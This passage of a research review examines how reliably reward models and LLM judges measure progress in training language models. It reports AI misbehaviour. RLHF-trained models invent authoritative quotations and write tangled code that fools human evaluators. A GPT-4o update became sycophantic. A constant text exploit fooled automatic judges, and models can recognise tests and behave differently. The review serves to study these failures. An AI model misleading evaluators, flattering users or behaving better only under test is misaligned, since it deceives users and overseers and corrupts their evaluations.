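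Other errors hardly matter. A bad response that the policy almost never writes has little influence on training, whatever its score. A response that scores below the policy's current average usually loses probability, so the exact size of the gap rarely matters.

Shang and colleagues used this to design a looser measure of accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Nobody yet has a test that takes little compute and reliably identifies the best reward model for a training run.

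### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are LLM judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check both. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7%.

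Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. A response received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to another model's reference answer, and −1 if not. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

They trace the difference to spurious correctness, which they define as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but does so because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

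| Spurious correctness (%) | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 62.4 |

This comparison alone can't establish the cause, since the two judges also differ in size and training. A better test is to train the same judge in two ways. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The R-Align method, which gives a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons are right, raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut spurious correctness to 29.2%.

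Lai and colleagues then used these judges to train Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. Its average rose to 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone and to 61.7 with the R-Align judge. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. Supervising the reasons added a little over 2 points in both cases. However, with the smaller R-Align judge, the score on a test of precise instruction following fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

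Lai and colleagues used one AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference explanations and to grade other judges' reasons against them. For HelpSteer3, Gemini worked from human reviewers' comments, but for the other two benchmarks it had only the label and made up a justification. A judge might therefore do well partly by reasoning like Gemini. Gemini itself had by far the lowest spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. People checked 53 of its grades and mostly agreed with them, but they compared the judge's reasons with Gemini's explanation and didn't write their own explanations.

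The paper may also understate how useful accuracy is, because one judge, RRM-32B, accounts for most of accuracy's low correlation with policy performance. Across all seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's average, compared with 0.95 for the share of cases in which both verdict and reasons were right. Without RRM-32B, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Still, a developer would want the test to predict a collapse like the one left out here.

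*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that depends less on Gemini. It splits the reasons that human experts wrote for HelpSteer3 into separate points and measures how many of them a judge also made. Training the judge on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21%, and rewarding matching reasons as well raised it to 37%. After the verdict-only training, the judge praised one response without comparing it to the other in 62% of its reasons, up from 18%.

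The policy benefited here too. On the second version of ArenaHard, it scored 69.1% on creative writing with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the other judge. On hard prompts, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Rewarding the reasons without the verdict failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. A language model still did the matching in this study, and a judge may reach its verdict in some other way and then write reasons to justify it. But supervising the reasons improved the policy in both studies, so a preference label evidently leaves out information that a reward model can use.

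### The best reward model depends on its use

The average test scores in the table, for two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, show how much depends on the algorithm.

| | Best-of-16 selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, 72.9 on RewardBench 2 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tülu 3, 49.8 on RewardBench 2 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The two columns average different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Replacing the second reward model with the first raises the selection score by 8.4 points but lowers the PPO score by 5.7 points, so whether the replacement helps depends on the algorithm.

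The starting policy matters as well. A reward model may clearly separate the responses that one policy writes but give nearly equal scores to everything another writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can therefore differ between two policies of equal quality. In their experiment with public reward models, the best choice changed from one policy to another. The reward model's size can matter too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable. It also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result.

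These results partly support the bottleneck claim, since changing only the reward model determined whether training worked. But they make the larger-gains reading harder to test, because the ranking of reward signals depends on the policy and algorithm that use them. A team that switches to a reward model with a higher benchmark score and sees no improvement might conclude that the reward wasn't its bottleneck, when the new reward model just didn't suit its policy.

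## Can evaluations tell a better method from chance and style?

A team may also miss a real improvement because its evaluation is too coarse, or see an apparent one that comes from luck or longer answers. Researchers mostly compare chat models using LLM judges, public votes or task benchmarks. AlpacaEval, a typical test with an LLM judge, has 805 fixed prompts. For each prompt, the judge estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than a baseline model's, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. Task benchmarks such as GSM8K need no judge, but they can't measure tone or tact.

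### How many prompts, and how many training runs?

Suppose that a model simply wins or loses on each prompt. With a true win rate of $p$ and $n$ prompts, the 95% interval is

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.5 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 9,600 prompts, or 12 times as many. For the gap between two models, the interval with 805 prompts is ±4.9 points if researchers treat the two win rates as independent.

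They needn't do so when both models answer the same prompts. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only model A beats the baseline, and $c$ the share on which only model B does. The gap is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 12% and $c$ is 8%, the gap is 4 points and the interval is ±3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The unpaired interval of ±4.9 would have left the result in doubt. Pairing helps because prompts on which both models win or both lose add no noise to the gap.

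*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on a stronger model's answers improved its results on 36 of 60 competition maths problems, while training on its own answers improved 19. The two methods disagreed on 21 problems, and training on the stronger model's answers did better on 19 of those. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.0002, compared with 0.0015 for an unpaired test.

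More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. If each method has $S$ runs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference on a single prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{n}$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. In Li's comparison of 20 losses, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If both methods vary that much, one run of each leaves an interval of ±6.4 points on the difference between their scores, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs of each reduce the interval to ±2.9 points, and reducing it to ±1 would take about 41 runs of each.

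A single training run can show an improvement that disappears with a different random seed. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, keeping those that agreed with the majority of its attempts. Three runs that differed only in their random seed changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

A model's test results can change even when it hasn't been trained. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem, it appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. They had set it to pick the most probable token every time, but the way the server batched requests still changed some answers. With 128 answers per problem, the model appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

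### Which published gains survive a second test?

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models on mathematics. Many of the original papers had relied on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On this test, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points between evaluation seeds and by up to 8 between computing clusters. Switching between two popular evaluation programs left one model's score unchanged but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7.

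They then tested every model under the same conditions and averaged ten runs on each of the smaller tests. The table compares some of the models with their starting models.

| Accuracy (%), before → after | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| Light-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
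| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the first three models, although Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 questions, but much of the gain didn't carry over to the 2025 questions. The gains of the last three models held up.

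Their verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh, since its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error implied by the published spreads. But STILL-3 gained no more than 1.7 points on any of the other five tests, so the improvement, if real, was mostly confined to AIME 2024.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning is more dependable than reinforcement learning. This doesn't cleanly support data over algorithms, because the starting points weren't equal. The first five models in the table began from models that had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while OpenThinker's starting model had not. Reinforcement learning did much better when it started from a model with only pre-training, as with Open Reasoner Zero.

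Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, keeping the stream of training problems, the number of fine-tuning examples and the evaluation nearly the same. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers raised accuracy on the 60 competition problems by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points in three runs. Fine-tuning on the model's own majority answers changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. They also changed the algorithm to reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. The longest of these three runs gained 1.6 points, and all three ended in endless repetition. Only the effect of better data clearly exceeds the noise, though the study covers one model, short training and only mathematics.

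A gain that holds up on re-testing can still be less than it seems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so the training had made its answers to these problems more reliable, which is useful, but had not made the problems newly solvable. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting and reports a modest gain in reasoning after longer training.

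### How much of the improvement is length?

Most chat prompts have no answer key, so a preference for an irrelevant feature can look like progress. The best-studied such feature is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. They grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the rise came from longer answers.

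They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length. For a response of $\ell$ tokens and a target length $L$, the reward is $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, which is highest at the target. An LLM-based test with 500 prompts compared each policy with the fine-tuned starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
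| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens: start, reward model, formula | 100, 230, 118 | 203, 257, 252 | 59, 94, 98 |

The reward models and the length formula gave nearly the same win rates, each with a margin of error of about ±4 points on 500 prompts. Either the policies learned little from the reward models that they couldn't have learned from a length formula, or the evaluation couldn't detect what else they learned.

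Length alone doesn't explain the judge's preferences, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave answers averaging 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the trained policy towards more descriptive text by discouraging padding and repetition.

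In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the judge's bias by changing only the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. Its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50% because it was also the baseline. The win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a formula to the judge's verdicts:

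$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty affect this model's results. The tanh flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. The corrected win rate is the average predicted win rate over the prompts with $\Delta$ set to zero. If two models are equally good but the length term adds 0.6 for one of them, that model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

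With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% for concise answers and 51.6% for detailed ones. The remaining gap may be justified, since some of the concise answers probably left out something useful.

### Style, errors and answers to no question

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked four LLM judges to rate answers on five qualities as well as overall. Across the models tested, the overall rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determines the overall rating, because a judge that favors an answer overall may rate all its qualities highly as a result.

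A second experiment is better evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered all of a model's answers to ArenaHard prompts and measured how far its score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The changes weren't equally large, since one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while a new tone affects every sentence. Even so, a judge that deducts so little for an important error is a poor measure of whether training has made a model more truthful.

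Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks rank eight leading models. ArenaHard's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. A method can therefore score higher on preference tests without improving as much on tests of knowledge and skill.

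Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how badly a judge can fail by building a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every question. The program had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time, and scored 83.0 on ArenaHard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from a raw 76.9% because the text was short.

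The text worked by confusing the judge, while ordinary boasts about the answer's quality won less than 1% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues searched for it deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about the errors judges make when nobody is trying to fool them. But it shows that a high score from a judge doesn't prove that the answers are good, which matters more when the same kind of judge also supplies the training reward.

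### Are newer judges more reliable?

Most of these experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight newer ones on LLMBar, a set of response pairs that tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instructions. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. The stronger judges were also much less biased towards responses with meaningless padding.

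Consistency alone doesn't make a judge accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that gave almost the same verdicts when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but had a severe bias towards the answer in one position. Running each comparison in both orders deals with this position bias.

Repeating a comparison with the same judge misses a large part of the uncertainty, because the verdict also depends on the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and with a different judge's verdict 76% of the time.

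A majority vote among several judges has the same limit as an ensemble of reward models, since shared mistakes don't cancel out. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, that falls to 82% under the model used in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

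### Choosing the best of many submissions

Human votes avoid some of these problems, but a developer can still choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased models and publish only the rating of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

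Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings biases the result upwards even if the models are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer free to publish either result would choose 1069.

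The size of the bias is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own simulation, the bias was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it points out that the bias fades as new votes come in.

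A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of at least 6 points. If 50 models were equally good, the highest-rated one should come out about 2.2 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 27 models, the error would be about 13 points, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. That is enough to reorder closely rated models, but not to make a weak model look strong.

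Real variants, however, differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects that a company able to hide its other scores has an incentive to game the site, and that the public loses useful information about how well its models usually do. The version that scores best on the site is also the one voters like most, and they may like it partly for its style.

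Developers can also raise a model's score by training on data similar to the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result is still a reason for caution about the many comparisons of training methods that use ArenaHard.

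### How much can corrections fix?

Dubois and colleagues give the strongest evidence that these faults can be corrected. Their length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The arena's ratings hadn't yet been corrected for length, so AlpacaEval's judge apparently favoured long answers more than human voters did. The improvement is likely but not certain (p = 0.07).

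Voters have stylistic preferences too, and the arena has since begun to adjust for them. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula. Length had the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later adjusted for tone and emoji as well, which lowered the rank of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 model. Scale AI's rival arena also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

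None of these corrections can fully separate the effects of style and quality with a regression on past votes, because the two often go together. A worked explanation, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. The corrections also adjust only for features that someone thought to include, as the success of the constant answer on length-controlled AlpacaEval shows.

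A high correlation across 38 models from many developers is also weak evidence that a benchmark can settle close comparisons. Those models range from very poor to excellent, so a benchmark can rank them well yet fail to order two versions of one model that differ only in their loss function. The claim that measurement is the bottleneck holds up well for those close comparisons, because gaps of 1 or 2 points are smaller than the error from using 805 prompts, let alone the error from relying on a single training run. The claim fails for larger effects, such as the 13 to 16 points that Xu and colleagues gained in every run from a stronger model's answers.

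More runs, paired tests and both orders of presentation can reduce chance error and position bias for any team that can pay for them. They don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, gave this as a reason for new evaluations when it announced a $3.1 billion valuation in October 2026. Its leaderboard now also checks whether models take actions nobody requested or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

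## How reliable is evaluation when outputs are hard to judge?

Evaluators can correct for length because it is easy to measure, but not for an error that no judge notices. During training, the policy earns reward for such an error, so the error becomes more common. During testing, judges with the same blind spot miss it again and record an improvement.

Suppose that a share $c$ of a policy's answers are correct. A judge approves correct answers with probability $h$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the false positive rate. If training changes $c$ to $c'$ and $f$ to $f'$ but leaves $h$ alone, the approval rate rises by

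$$(h-f)(c'-c) \;+\; (1-c')(f'-f)$$

The first term measures real progress and the second measures persuasion. With $h = 80\%$, $f = 30\%$ and $c = 50\%$, getting 10 points more answers right adds 5 points of approval, while making the wrong answers 20 points more convincing adds 10. A careless judge with a fixed false positive rate $f$ would only understate progress, since $h - f$ is less than 1, but training can raise $f$, which increases approval even when no more answers are right.

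### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how reliably people evaluate model outputs on two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

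Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the coding task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

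| Before → after RLHF | Reading, verdicts on arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs approved (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. On the reading task with the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

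On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that looked authoritative, whereas the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsense. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which pushed evaluators to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote.

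A reward that imitated people more closely would have helped little. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when wrong.

### A dispute over the set-up

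The reading result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages to about 482 tokens before the policy received them. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. A policy can only guess at such questions. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. In reruns of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

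Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full passages, a newer Llama model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model but still truncated the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers stand by their claim, replying that truncation is common in RLHF software and that people short of time can't check long documents either. The second point fairly describes many labelling jobs, but their own evaluators did have the passage, and the paper had presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward can't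 be based on the facts, but not of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

The programming result is more credible, although truncation affected it too. Roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the limit, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the study had only ten evaluators, and the p-value for the rise in their error rates was 0.049. Nobody has repeated either human study with the faults fixed.

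Two of the reruns from this dispute also help test the bottleneck claim. They used the same newer model and the same algorithm, but differed in how much of the passage the policy and the reward model could read. The run with more of the passage reached 72%, while the other learned almost nothing, and changing the loss could not have supplied the text it was missing.

### An update that passed its tests

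A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

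Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. It released the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

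The A/B test results were less independent of the training signal than they looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics for its A/B tests, so the same kind of user approval helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on those tests.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI blames the rewards and the tests, and does not mention the reinforcement learning algorithm. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns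 block a launch.

This failure was also fairly easy to catch. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, partly from user reports. A subtly wrong proof or a flawed safety argument wouldn't draw that kind of response. The complaint about graders also continues. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted, though this is one writer's impression rather than a measurement.

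### When experts can't agree

Some outputs, such as research proposals, are hard to judge even for specialists with no deadline, because the answer won't be known for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limiting how often a proposal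 could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of those pairs, but that score may overstate its skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the expected top score would have been about 60%. There is some evidence of real skill, because Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, and improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately.

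Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time.

Other LLM judges have some of the same problems. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was three more correct answers.

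The 77% needs to be read as carefully as the 60%, because it describes the clearest cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, the researchers hardly agreed. The labels are also quick opinions. The published schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, which confirms a forum commenter's estimate of about ten minutes each. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could in principle be right, and *TASTE* would still count it as wrong.

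A developer who wanted to train a model to write better proposals would have to train the reward model on labels that experts barely agree on. No test afterwards could show whether the proposals had improved or had just become more appealing to the people who label them.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when the judge is right about every output, evaluation can fail if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises three tests in four. The measured rate is 1%. Adding more tests of the same kind would only make that wrong figure more precise. Training could also lower the measured rate from 4% to 1% just by teaching the model to recognise tests, and the test results would look the same as if its behaviour had improved.

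If a model often recognises tests, its test results can't establish whether it behaves just as well when nobody is testing it.

### What happens when a failure can be measured

Progress can be very fast where good measurements exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one failure at a time. They iterated for up to 48 hours.

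1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a method, which can change the training objective, the data or both.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks for that failure and checks that its general abilities haven't clearly declined.

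Each benchmark result is expressed as the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score 9%, while the ordinary average would be 41%.

| Failure | Behaviour measured | Gap closed by the best method |
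|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
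| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers to what it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to improve their scores on these benchmarks, so the tests they never saw matter more. On a hidden benchmark for each failure, the top method beat the untrained model in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the failure and then grades the conversation. The trained models did better on this test in almost every case. Gains from improving a single benchmark did not generalise, so the agents needed several different measurements of each failure.

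Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to submit one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The check on general abilities was also loose. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

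The study supports the view that measurement is the bottleneck, though measuring a failure well took several benchmarks, a hidden test and a lot of policing. With these in place, agents costing about $4 an hour found useful methods within hours. Nobody could run such a search for research proposals, because there is no comparable way to measure their quality.

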